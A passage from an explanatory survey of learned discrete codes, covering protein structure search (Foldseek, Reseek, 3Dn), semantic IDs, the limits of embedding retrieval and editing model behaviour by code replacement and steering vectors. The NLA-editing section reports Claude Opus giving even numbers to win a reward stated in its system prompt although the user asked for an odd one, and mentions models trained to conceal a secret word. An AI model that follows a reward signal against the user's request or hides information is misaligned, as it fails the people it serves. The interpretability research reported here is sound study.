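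The median change in −log p was 0.11, which lowers the continuation's probability by about a tenth, and 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely. The most harmful split raised −log p by 4.02, which makes the continuation about 56 times less likely. Edit distance can't distinguish between these cases.

Wolf and colleagues also applied as many as 20 splits in a row. More splits did more harm on average, but the increase common to all sentences accounted for only 36% of the variation in harm. Another 43% depended on the sentence, and the remaining 21% on which tokens they split. In nine of the 16 sentences, each further split did more harm than the one before, while in four it did less.

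Spelling errors show a similar mismatch between edit distance and meaning. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that character-level noise changed token sequences about six to ten times as much as word-level noise at the same nominal level. A misspelled word can break into several unfamiliar tokens and still be easy for a person to understand, while deleting "not" removes one token and can reverse a sentence's meaning.

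A substitution matrix wouldn't fully solve this problem, because it gives a pair of tokens the same score wherever they occur, while the effect of swapping one for the other depends on the sentence. It would have the same limitation with learned codes whose meaning depends on their neighbours. For those codes, a more direct test is to run the decoder on both sequences and compare the outputs.

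## Indexing and searching by code

An edit distance compares two sequences, so searching a collection this way means repeating the calculation for every item, which takes too long when there are millions. Search systems therefore build an index in advance to skip most of the comparisons.

### Looking up codes

An inverted index lists, for each code, every item in which it occurs, like the index at the back of a book. Suppose three recordings have the codes 3 7 2 5 (A), 7 2 8 (B) and 2 6 7 (C). The index is:

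| Code | Recordings |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | A |
| 5 | A |
| 6 | C |
| 7 | A, B, C |
| 8 | B |

To find recordings that contain 7 followed by 2, a computer can read the lists for 7 and 2 and keep the recordings that appear on both. This returns all three recordings, although C has the codes in the wrong order. An index of short runs of codes avoids this error because its entry for "7 2" would list only A and B. Biologists call a run of k letters a k-mer, so "7 2" would be a 2-mer.

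Longer runs also have much shorter lists. A million sequences of 300 letters have 300 million positions. With an alphabet of 20 equally common letters, the list for one letter has 15 million entries, while the list for a 6-mer has about five. But longer runs are less likely to stay intact in a related sequence. If each letter has a 60% chance of staying the same, a 6-mer has only about a 5% chance of surviving. *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* (Sahakyan, Mutz and colleagues, 2025) describes how BLAST and FASTA, two classic tools for searching protein sequences, used k-mers to search much faster, with some loss of accuracy.

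Sivic and Zisserman brought this kind of index to images in 2003. They represented small patches of film frames as vectors, clustered the vectors, and treated each cluster as a "visual word". A user could mark an object in one frame, and an inverted index would find other frames with the same visual words. The method works only if patches of the same object usually fall into the same cluster, but nobody has to know what any visual word means.

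### Looking up vectors

An inverted index of coordinates would be useless for dense vectors, because nearly every coordinate is non-zero in every item. An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. For a million vectors of 768 numbers each, that takes 768 million multiplications.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids comparing the query with every vector. One method clusters the vectors in advance and compares the query only with the vectors in the nearest few clusters. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, checking ten of them covers 1% of the collection. Another method links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. Both can miss the true nearest neighbour, for instance when it lies in a nearby cluster that the search didn't check.

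The clustering method is itself an inverted index, with cluster numbers as the codes. Many systems also use product quantization to compress the vectors. With eight codebooks of 256 codes, a vector of 768 numbers shrinks from 3,072 bytes to 8. For each query, the system computes 2,048 distances, one for each code, then estimates the distance to any item with eight look-ups and a sum.

So a search engine for dense vectors may use discrete codes for most of its computation, which makes it faster but no easier to understand. Users see a ranked list, and nobody has to look at the codes. When Zhan and colleagues looked for topics in codes of this type, they had to work out the topics from examples.

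### Turning protein structures into strings

Protein search is the clearest case of learned codes making search practical. A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Related proteins often keep similar shapes long after their amino acids have changed, so biologists look for proteins with similar shapes to work out what an unfamiliar protein does.

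Programs that predict protein structures have made it much harder to search those structures by brute force. One public database holds over 214 million predicted structures and another over 617 million. TM-align, a popular tool that compares structures by superimposing them, would need a month on one processor core to search 100 million structures. In *Fast and accurate protein structure search with Foldseek*, van Kempen, Kim and colleagues (2023) write that such tools are slow because they have no quick filter like k-mer lookup, and because changing one part of an alignment affects how well all the other parts fit.

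Foldseek turns each structure into a string over an alphabet of 20 learned letters, called 3Di. It encodes a protein as follows:

1. For each residue, it finds a partner, usually the residue closest in space. The rule for measuring closeness favours partners from distant parts of the chain.
2. It describes the two residues and their immediate neighbours in the chain by ten numbers: seven for angles, one for the distance between the residues, and two for how far apart they are along the chain.
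3. A small neural network turns the ten numbers into a point on a plane. The nearest of 20 fixed points gives the letter.

A protein of 300 residues thus becomes a string of 300 letters. The search then has three stages:

1. A filter looks for 6-mers or 7-mers that are identical or similar in the two strings. It requires two matches with the same offset. For example, letters 10 to 15 of the query might match letters 110 to 115 of a stored protein, and letters 40 to 45 might match letters 140 to 145. Unrelated proteins seldom match twice like this by chance.
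2. For the proteins that remain, Foldseek finds the best alignment between any stretch of the query and any stretch of the stored protein. It scores each pair of 3Di letters with a substitution matrix and adds a score for the pair of amino acids.
3. It ranks the results by combining the alignment score with two measures of how well the three-dimensional coordinates agree.

The letters therefore find and align the candidates, but the coordinates still help to decide their order.

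### Speed and missed matches

Van Kempen and colleagues tested Foldseek on 11,211 structures that experts had sorted into groups of related proteins. For each query, they measured sensitivity as the share of its relatives that ranked above the first protein with a different overall fold. Foldseek was 86% as sensitive as Dali, another established structural tool, and 88% as sensitive as TM-align.

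Foldseek took 6 seconds to search an early version of the AlphaFold database, with about 365,000 structures, for relatives of the enzyme that copies the COVID-19 virus's genome. The same search took 33 hours with TM-align and 10 days with Dali. All of Foldseek's top ten results were known relatives.

A small average loss can still matter in a particular search. *Dali server* describes a case in which Foldseek missed the second- and third-best Dali matches, which had led to the study's discoveries. In contrast, *A proteome-wide structural systems approach reveals insights into protein families*, a study of herpesviruses, got similar groups of proteins from both tools and used Foldseek alone for its larger searches.

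Some of the misses come from the codes themselves. Levy Karin and Steinegger, who helped develop Foldseek, explain in *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* (2025) that structures made mostly of helices can become one letter repeated many times. The filter ignores such repeats. The letters also don't capture similarities between regions with no stable shape.

Describing proteins piece by piece can reveal matches that superimposing them whole would miss. Two related proteins may contain the same pieces joined at different angles, so no single rotation fits them all. Van Kempen and colleagues examined 1,675 high-scoring matches that seemed wrong because the overall shapes differed, and found proteins whose pieces Foldseek had aligned correctly despite their different orientations.

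### Why the letters work

An ordinary VQ-VAE learns codes from which it can rebuild its own input. Van Kempen and colleagues instead trained theirs on pairs of matching residues from proteins with similar structures. They gave the encoder the ten numbers for one residue and trained the decoder to predict the ten numbers for the other.

Suppose that one angle hardly varies between related proteins, while a certain distance varies at random. A codebook would need to record both to rebuild the original residue, but only the angle to predict the matching residue in a related protein, because the distance in one protein doesn't help predict the distance in the other. Training the codebook to predict the matching residue therefore favours letters that stay the same as proteins evolve, which a search for related proteins requires.

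They also trained 100 versions of the network from different starting values and kept the one that searched best on proteins held back from training. They used search results in a similar way to choose the rule for finding each residue's partner. They fitted the substitution matrix to the same kind of matching residues, so two letters that often replace each other in related proteins count as a partial match.

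Earlier structural alphabets described short pieces of the chain, and their letters were most informative in loops, which change easily as proteins evolve. 3Di letters are most informative in the protein's core, which tends to be conserved. Neither training nor selection required a letter to mean something to a biologist.

### Is an alphabet of 20 letters enough?

Van Kempen and colleagues chose an alphabet of 20 letters as a compromise. A larger alphabet holds more information but increases the number of possible k-mers, from 64 million 6-mers with 20 letters to about 4.1 billion with 40. In their experiments, larger alphabets improved sensitivity only slightly.

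In *Protein structure alignment by Reseek improves sensitivity to remote homologs*, Edgar (2024) suggests that the gains were small because there were too few examples to fit a larger substitution matrix. Edgar's tool, Reseek, describes each residue by its amino acid and eight structural features, such as the distance to its nearest neighbour in space. Each structural feature has its own 16-letter alphabet, so with the 20 amino acids there are 20 × 16⁸, or about 86 billion, possible combinations. A single substitution matrix covering all of them would need more than 10²¹ scores. Reseek needs only 1,298 because it uses a separate matrix for each feature and takes a weighted sum of the results.

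Edgar compared every protein in a similar benchmark with every other. The table gives the share of related pairs that each tool found when its threshold allowed an average of one or ten false matches per query.

| Tool | Time (seconds) | One false match | Ten false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST, amino acids only | 127 | 11% | 13% |
| Dali | 410,000 | 17% | 44% |
| TM-align | 370,000 | 24% | 42% |
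| Foldseek | 78 | 22% | 41% |
| Reseek, fast setting | 49 | 32% | 39% |
| Reseek, sensitive setting | 178 | 34% | 48% |

Searching with discrete codes can be at least as accurate as searching with the coordinates they come from. Reseek's matrices record which differences are common between related proteins, and this may help more than exact coordinates. The results also depend on how many errors a user will accept. Dali finds fewer relatives than Foldseek at the stricter threshold but more at the looser one.

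### An alphabet designed to be readable

A biologist can see that two residues have the same 3Di letter, but cannot easily tell what the residues have in common. In *An interpretable alphabet for local protein structure search*, Zerefa, Cool and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the neural network that learned the letters, and propose an alternative, 3Dn, built from features they defined themselves.

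For each residue, they considered the other residues within 15 ångströms (1.5 nanometres), except those within five places of it along the chain. They divided the surrounding sphere into 250 sections of equal volume and distinguished four kinds of local structure, including helices and sheets. Counting the neighbours of each kind in each section gives 1,000 numbers.

In a related protein, a neighbour may have moved into the next section. Zerefa and colleagues therefore spread each count over several sections, according to how often neighbours had moved between them in a set of aligned proteins. They clustered the resulting vectors into 20 groups and gave each group a letter.

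Each letter has a typical neighbourhood that a biologist can see in a diagram. Letter 16 marks residues with the fewest neighbours, about six on average, and letter 14 marks helices in a particular direction from the residue's side chain. These descriptions follow from how the alphabet was built, so biologists don't have to infer them from examples. Zerefa and colleagues support the descriptions with diagrams and links to known chemical properties, but they don't test whether the letters help biologists judge a match.

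They tested the alphabets on searches for three increasingly distant levels of similarity, using the same measure of sensitivity as van Kempen and colleagues:

| Representation | Family | Superfamily | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Dn | 0.814 | 0.393 | 0.085 |
| The 1,000 numbers behind 3Dn | 0.886 | 0.503 | 0.121 |
| 3Di | 0.830 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| 3Di and amino acids, as in Foldseek | 0.864 | 0.491 | 0.133 |
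| 3Di and 3Dn | 0.874 | 0.495 | 0.151 |

The readable alphabet was 2% less sensitive than 3Di for families, 9% for superfamilies and 21% for folds. This loss seems to come from reducing 1,000 numbers to 20 letters rather than from the readable features themselves, since the same features outperformed 3Di at every level before clustering. But comparing the full vectors is much slower. Zerefa and colleagues also trained a VQ-VAE on the neighbour counts, and it worked less well than their clustering method.

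Using both alphabets gave better results than using either alone, which suggests that they capture different information. The combined score is a weighted sum of the two alphabets' scores, so a biologist could explain only the part that comes from 3Dn.

### Searching for proteins with embeddings

Several newer tools represent a whole protein as one dense vector. Sahakyan and colleagues describe TM-vec, which reads a protein's amino acids and is trained so that the cosine similarity of two vectors predicts the two proteins' TM-score, TM-align's measure of structural similarity. Progres turns a structure into a vector of 128 numbers. It can compare hundreds of structures with a large database in a couple of minutes, and its developers found it more sensitive than the best earlier methods at detecting proteins with the same fold.

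Dense embeddings, such as those Progres uses, can also be searched quickly. However, Progres doesn't provide an alignment showing which parts of two proteins match. It was also trained on single domains, the parts of a protein that fold independently, so it has to split larger proteins before searching. Zerefa and colleagues say that whole-protein embeddings work poorly when only part of a protein has been conserved.

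Another tool, pLM-BLAST, keeps a separate vector for each residue and aligns the two series of vectors. This produces an alignment without codes, but Sahakyan and colleagues note that it limits search speed. The main benefit of letters for finding matching parts is therefore that they allow a k-mer filter.

Letters are also a convenient target for other models to predict. ProstT5, a language model for proteins, translates amino acids directly into 3Di letters. According to Levy Karin and Steinegger, searching with these predicted letters is 400 to 4,000 times faster than first predicting each full structure with AlphaFold2 and then running Foldseek.

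### Semantic IDs

A code sequence can also identify an item. Recommendation systems traditionally give each product or video an arbitrary number. A semantic ID is instead a short sequence of codes computed from a description of the item, so similar items tend to have similar IDs.

Rajput, Mehta and colleagues introduced a well-known version, TIGER, in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023). A text model first turns a product's title, brand and other details into a dense embedding. Residual quantization then converts the embedding into three codes for the product's ID, each from a codebook of 256. A second network takes the IDs of the products a customer has chosen so far and predicts the ID of the next one, code by code, so the system doesn't need to compare a query vector with every product.

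For example, a shampoo might have the ID 5 23 7, a conditioner 5 23 61, and a lipstick 118 4 9. The shampoo and the conditioner share a prefix because their embeddings are close. Rajput and colleagues found that the first code roughly matched the shop's product categories.

Random nested regions would show some of this pattern too. Rajput and colleagues tested codes made by cutting the embedding space at random. These codes gave better recommendations than IDs unrelated to the product, but worse ones than the learned codes. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the embedding, regardless of the codebook.

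Very similar products can receive the same three codes, which is called a collision. This happens even when there are far fewer products than the 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible IDs. TIGER tells such products apart by adding a fourth number, which, unlike the first three, carries no information about the product. If the shampoo comes in two sizes, their IDs might be 5 23 7 0 and 5 23 7 1.

A new product can receive an ID before anyone has bought it, because the ID depends only on the product's description. If the network predicts that ID's first three codes for a customer who buys similar things, TIGER can recommend the new product. The network can also generate an ID that belongs to no product, so the system has to check its output against a list of existing IDs.

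The embedding determines what the codes can represent. A phone and a phone case may have different descriptions but often sell together. An embedding of the descriptions might place them far apart, while an embedding trained on purchases might place them close enough for their codes to share a prefix. A person who sees a shared prefix can tell that the system treats two products as similar, but not in what respect.

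### Which results a single vector can return

Searching with one dense vector per item can make some combinations of results impossible to retrieve, a limit that an inverted index of words doesn't share. Suppose documents A, B and C have the one-number embeddings 1, 2 and 3. The system multiplies each embedding by the query's number and returns the two documents with the highest scores. A positive query returns B and C and a negative one returns A and B, so no query returns A and C.

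In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove a general version. Suppose there are n documents, and every set of k documents must be the top result for some query. All vectors have length 1 and d coordinates. Each correct document must also score at least 2γ higher than every other document, so that small errors don't change the results. Then

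d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k documents.

The proof takes two different result sets, S and T, with a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. For the S query, i must score at least 2γ higher than j, and for the T query, j must score at least 2γ higher than i. These opposite rankings require the two queries to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

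With γ = 0.1, the minimum number of coordinates is:

| Documents | Sets of 2 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 713 | 6,177 |

The largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096 coordinates, so the limit is an obstacle for systems that must be able to return any set of 1,000 documents, but it hardly matters for systems that return pairs.

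Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a person likes, and its 1,000 queries are simple questions such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct answers. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them.

Most leading embedding models failed to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100. Even when the collection held only the 46 relevant documents, none could reliably put both of a query's correct documents in the top 20. BM25, a standard method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones, was almost perfect on the full test. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the smaller collection with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.

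The proved limit doesn't explain these failures. For pairs drawn from 46 documents, the formula requires only three coordinates. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 coordinates were enough. The models they tested had at least 1,024.

### Replies to LIMIT

Later work mostly supports the view that the number of coordinates is seldom the main problem. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) study the retrieval of sets of k documents from a collection of n. They prove that a number of coordinates proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the widest possible gap between correct and incorrect documents, up to a constant factor. For sets of ten, growing the collection from a million documents to a billion raises this number by only about 60%.

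In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested vector retrieval on real document collections. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, used the known answers to search for a vector that would rank the correct documents first. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly all of the 20 data sets, while trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%.

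On LIMIT, one model saw all 46 documents in training and learned its training queries perfectly, but it found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries. A multi-vector model, which keeps a vector for each token and matches the query's tokens individually, found 99.8%.

This is good evidence that suitable query vectors exist, but Wikum and colleagues needed the answers to find them, whereas an encoder has only the words of the query. They also prove that learning to produce such vectors can be extremely hard for a large class of training methods, though the proof uses an artificial task that they admit may not resemble real searches.

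Other findings suggest that embedding size sometimes matters. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches that used embeddings with at most 384 coordinates, and attributed 40.2% of the failures to too few coordinates. It may be hard to tell from a failed search, though, whether the embedding was too small or badly trained. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) found that larger embeddings kept improving results on tasks similar to the training task, with diminishing gains, but made results worse on some other tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) construct queries and documents for which a single vector would have to be exponentially large, while a multi-vector representation can stay fairly small.

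Converting a single vector into codes by product quantization doesn't remove the limit, because the codes only stand for rounded vectors in the same space. An inverted index avoids the limit by keeping a separate list for every word or code, which amounts to using a vector with one coordinate for each vocabulary entry.

### Fast, accurate and explainable search

Weller and colleagues also tested the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro on LIMIT, giving it the 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. Reading a whole collection this way would be far too slow for millions of documents, so search engines usually find candidates with a fast method and rank them with a slower one. Foldseek works similarly, using a k-mer filter first and checking the coordinates at the end.

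To explain a match, a person needs to know which parts of the two items agree and what those parts mean. BM25 provides both, because the matching parts are words. Foldseek's alignment shows which residues agree, but a person can't tell from a shared 3Di letter what those residues have in common. This kind of explanation doesn't require codes, because the sparse features that Clavié and colleagues extracted from dense retrievers can also serve as search terms, and many have recognisable topics.

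Users also need to know how likely a match is to have arisen by chance. Protein search tools usually report an E-value, the number of equally good matches that chance should produce. Edgar found that Foldseek's E-values were far too low. Users who accepted only matches with an E-value below one in a million still got about one false match for every ten queries, roughly 100,000 times as many as the E-value implied. Reseek's E-values were close to the measured error rates. Reseek's total score is a sum over nine features, so a biologist could in principle see how much each one contributed to a match.

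## Changing a representation by replacing its codes

Comparing and searching leave a model as it is, while editing changes what the model does next. A good edit has to meet three tests:

- **Effect:** the output changes in the intended way.
- **Selectivity:** everything else stays the same.
- **Predictability:** a person can foresee the result from the code's description.

Suppose a code in an image model is described as "blurred background", and someone puts it into a sharp photograph of a dog. The edit is effective if the background blurs, selective if the dog still looks like the same dog, and predictable if the description was enough to predict both results. Trying every code and keeping the best picture might produce an equally good photograph, but it wouldn't show that anyone understood the code.

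### Switching states in a small network

Replacing codes worked most clearly in the small model that Tamkin and colleagues trained on a machine with 100 states. At a given digit, they replaced the active code with one that normally fires in a different state, then ran the rest of the model. If the codes do what their descriptions suggest, the model should then predict the next digit as if the machine were in that other state.

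They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q through their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

J(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Tamkin and colleagues rescaled it so that the gap between the original prediction and the target state's prediction counted as 1. Suppose the original state always leads to a 3 and the target state always leads to a 7. An edit that moves half of the probability from 3 to 7 scores 0.31, and one that moves 90% scores 0.05, so an edit can score near 0 while leaving some probability on the old outcome.

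Over 500 random changes of state, replacing the state codes in the feedforward blocks moved the prediction most of the way to the target's. Replacing codes that stand for a state plus the following digit worked better, making the prediction almost identical to the target's. Replacing the code in only one block, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect.

This is probably because each block adds its output to the model's running total. If an editor changes the code in one block, the others still add vectors for the old state. Someone who changed the code in only one block might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

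These edits were effective, and they were predictable because each code's description named the state that the model should switch to. They provide little evidence about selectivity, because the machine's next step depends only on its current state and the model therefore had almost nothing else to preserve.

### Steering a text towards a topic

An edit to ordinary text must preserve much more, such as the subject of the prompt, the grammar and the facts already mentioned. Tamkin and colleagues tried to change the topic of texts written by their 24-layer Wikipedia model, using topic codes that they had filtered by hand. They activated these codes at every token of the prompt and the generated text.

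In each attention head that had a code for the topic, the researchers replaced either one of the eight active codes with the topic code or all eight with copies of it. If a head had several codes for the topic, the first method replaced that many active codes. The table gives the percentage of texts that mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No edit | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
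| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, replacing one code raised the count from 11 to 17 for films and from 8 to 13 for songs. Chance could explain either of these increases, but the others are too large to be explained that way.

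The model's continuations often connected the new topic to the prompt quite naturally. With the codes for songs, the model continued "The team won" with a Grammy award for a gospel album. With the codes for football, it continued "The war was fought" with a reference to an American football team in 1946.

A text counted as mentioning a topic if it contained any word from a short list. The football list had eight words, including "goal", "player" and "league". The video game list had only "game", so a football report that used the word would also have counted. This test doesn't measure whether a text was really about the topic, still made sense, or kept anything else from the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues ran similar tests on their model of children's stories, where mentions of flowers rose from 0% to 90% and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. They describe the generated stories as often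 incoherent, though mostly grammatical.

Topic steering is therefore effective, but nobody measured its selectivity. It is predictable for codes already chosen because they seemed to track a topic. A fairer way to test predictability would be to describe a random sample of codes, predict what each would do, and then activate them.

Replacing all eight codes also erases whatever else the head was contributing. For football, this replaced only 64 of the 3,072 codes active at each token (2%), in eight of the model's 384 heads, but those heads could no longer carry any information about the rest of the text.

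The edit also becomes stronger, because eight copies of a code add up to a vector eight times as long as the code, while eight perpendicular codes of the same length would add up to one only √8 ≈ 2.8 times as long. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because the eight codes normally active all resemble the same activation. The higher percentages could therefore come from the extra strength, the loss of competing information, or both. Filling the same heads with eight copies of an unrelated code would show how much damage the erasure does by itself.

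### Editing a description in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in text and rebuilds them from it, lets people edit words instead of codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the activation as follows:

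1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description.
2. The NLA's reconstructor turned the original and the edited descriptions into two activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a difference vector, Δ.
3. They rescaled Δ and added it to the model's own activation, h, at the end of the first line:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The final edit is therefore a dense vector with a strength, α, that the researcher chooses. The words determine only the added vector's direction, so at α = 0.5 it is half as long as h whether the editor changed one word or twenty.

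At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count only about half of the attempts as successful, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried replacing h entirely with the activation rebuilt from the edited description. This didn't change Opus's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used a layer already known to be involved in planning rhymes. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens. As in the state machine, an edit in one place can fail because the same information remains elsewhere.

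The edited description in this experiment contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have just made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of the last character of the formula, averaged the difference vectors from five descriptions, and added the average at that character.

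Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number. The edited words didn't tell the model to choose an odd number, so the vector seems to have changed something that the choice depends on. However, the original behaviour was fragile. It changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

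Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the difference vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the vector affects the choice, but not that the original description accurately described a belief.

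Results from Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that a difference vector could carry a message of this kind. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, an NLA's description of the difference included the secret word.

Adding the vector to a prompt that doesn't mention rewards could test the weaker reading. If the model still avoided even numbers, the vector would be acting as an instruction by itself. This matters to someone who wants to use the edit to confirm what the model was thinking, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to control the model, because the edit's effect was predictable from its wording either way.

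### Replacing image tokens

A VQ-VAE arranges its codes in a grid, and each code mostly describes one part of the picture. A 32-by-32 grid for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels has one code for every 4-by-4 block, so replacing a code should mainly change a small area. Newer image tokenizers can produce a sequence with no such layout. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) studied one called TiTok, which represents a whole picture with 32 tokens from a codebook of 4,096, or 384 bits at 12 bits per token.

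The tokenizer has too few bits to describe each area of the picture separately. Its tokens aren't tied to places, so one token can encode a property of the whole picture, such as its brightness, and the decoder can apply that everywhere. Replacing this token then affects the whole picture.

Lao Beyer and colleagues wanted to find out what each of the 32 positions represents. They sorted a large collection of photographs by properties such as lighting, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. For each position, they averaged the code vectors within each group and measured how much the averages differed between groups. For several properties, only a few positions showed large differences.

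They then tried all 4,096 codes at one position at a time and kept the one that changed the picture most. Many of the resulting pictures were still realistic, and most changes matched the property they had linked to that position. A reader therefore needs to know both the code and what its position controls.

One simple way to edit a picture is to copy the token at the relevant position from another picture. This worked for background blur, lighting and sharpness on almost any photograph, even when the two pictures had nothing else in common. Copying an animal's pose or the direction of its gaze worked only sometimes, possibly because blur is much the same in any picture, while a pose depends on the kind of body shown.

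These edits look effective and predictable for a few general properties, but the only evidence is example pictures. There is no success rate and no measure of how much else changed. Lao Beyer and colleagues also got satisfactory edits from only one of the TiTok models they tried.

Some replacements change very little. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes an image generator that can revise tokens it has already chosen. To train this ability, its developers replaced some tokens with others from the same cluster and found that the resulting pictures usually looked similar, with only slightly lower quality. A small change after a swap may therefore mean that the two codes are nearly interchangeable, even if the position is important.

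A tokenizer can also learn to support swaps. In *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one on sequences that mix tokens from two pictures. A second network had to recover the mixed tokens from the decoded picture, which forced the decoder to use all of them. A third network penalised unrealistic pictures. In one example, swapping tokens transferred a zebra's stripes to a dog, while other tokenizers produced visible artifacts.

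Zhao and colleagues use continuous tokens, which are dense vectors with no codebook. An editor can still exchange these tokens one at a time, so swapping requires separate parts but not discrete ones. The researchers also scored how realistic pictures stay as one picture's tokens gradually change into those of a similar picture, with 1 as the best score. The discrete tokenizers they tested scored between 0.44 and 0.75, and the continuous ones between 0.64 and 0.74. When they trained their own tokenizer without requiring it to recover mixed tokens, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.62, which suggests that training matters more here than discreteness.

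### Steering with dense vectors

Researchers can also control language models this way without codes or descriptions. To make a steering vector, a researcher collects activations from texts that show a behaviour and from similar texts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes another method, in which the researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups and uses the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the vector. The researcher then multiplies the vector by a strength, which can differ between layers and tokens, and adds the result to the model's activations.

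The average can be misleading. If the activations differ by (1, 1) in one pair of texts and by (1, −1) in another, the average difference is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from both. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

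Sparse autoencoders supply directions that already have labels. A common way to edit with them is to set the strength of one feature, z_f, to a chosen value α and rebuild the activation. The researcher also adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Since the decoder is linear, the result is

x + (α − z_f) w_f,

where x is the original activation and w_f is the feature's direction. This is a steering vector whose length depends on how active the feature already was.

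AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests such methods on ordinary instructions. A language model gives each steered answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the target concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The first rating measures the intended effect and the other two measure part of selectivity, so this is a much better test than a word list.

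In the original AxBench results, sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple methods, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results underestimated sparse autoencoders. They chose and labelled features by matching them to the tags people had given to posts on question-and-answer websites, and kept only features that seemed likely to affect the output. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, but still didn't match prompting.

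Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each feature. They tried 20 strengths with 20 answers each, or 400 answers per feature and label. Replacing codes avoids most of this work when each codebook has one active code. Jørgensen and Hansen's features were selected, as were Tamkin and colleagues' topic codes, so the results don't show how well a typical feature would work.

### When strength changes what an edit does

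A label can also be right at one strength and wrong at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a small Qwen model with a feature labelled as the model's disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers about itself contained such a disclaimer. At the highest strength they tried, none did, although an editor relying on the label would have expected more. At half that strength, the model often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

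Edits can also interact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could suppress each of three features alone without harming unrelated tasks. When they suppressed all three together, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre were still grammatical but had placeholders instead of content. A strict automatic check detected this failure in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the activations were disturbed by the same amount in random directions.

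The usual checks, which look for repeated passages and texts of the wrong length, can miss such damage. Texts sometimes passed them even when the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Topic steering in the Wikipedia model changes between 4 and 11 codebooks at once, so it could have similar side effects that a list of football words would not reveal.

Editing features labelled as abstract abilities may have even less predictable effects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test of three features that seemed linked to reasoning. Strengthening each one lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

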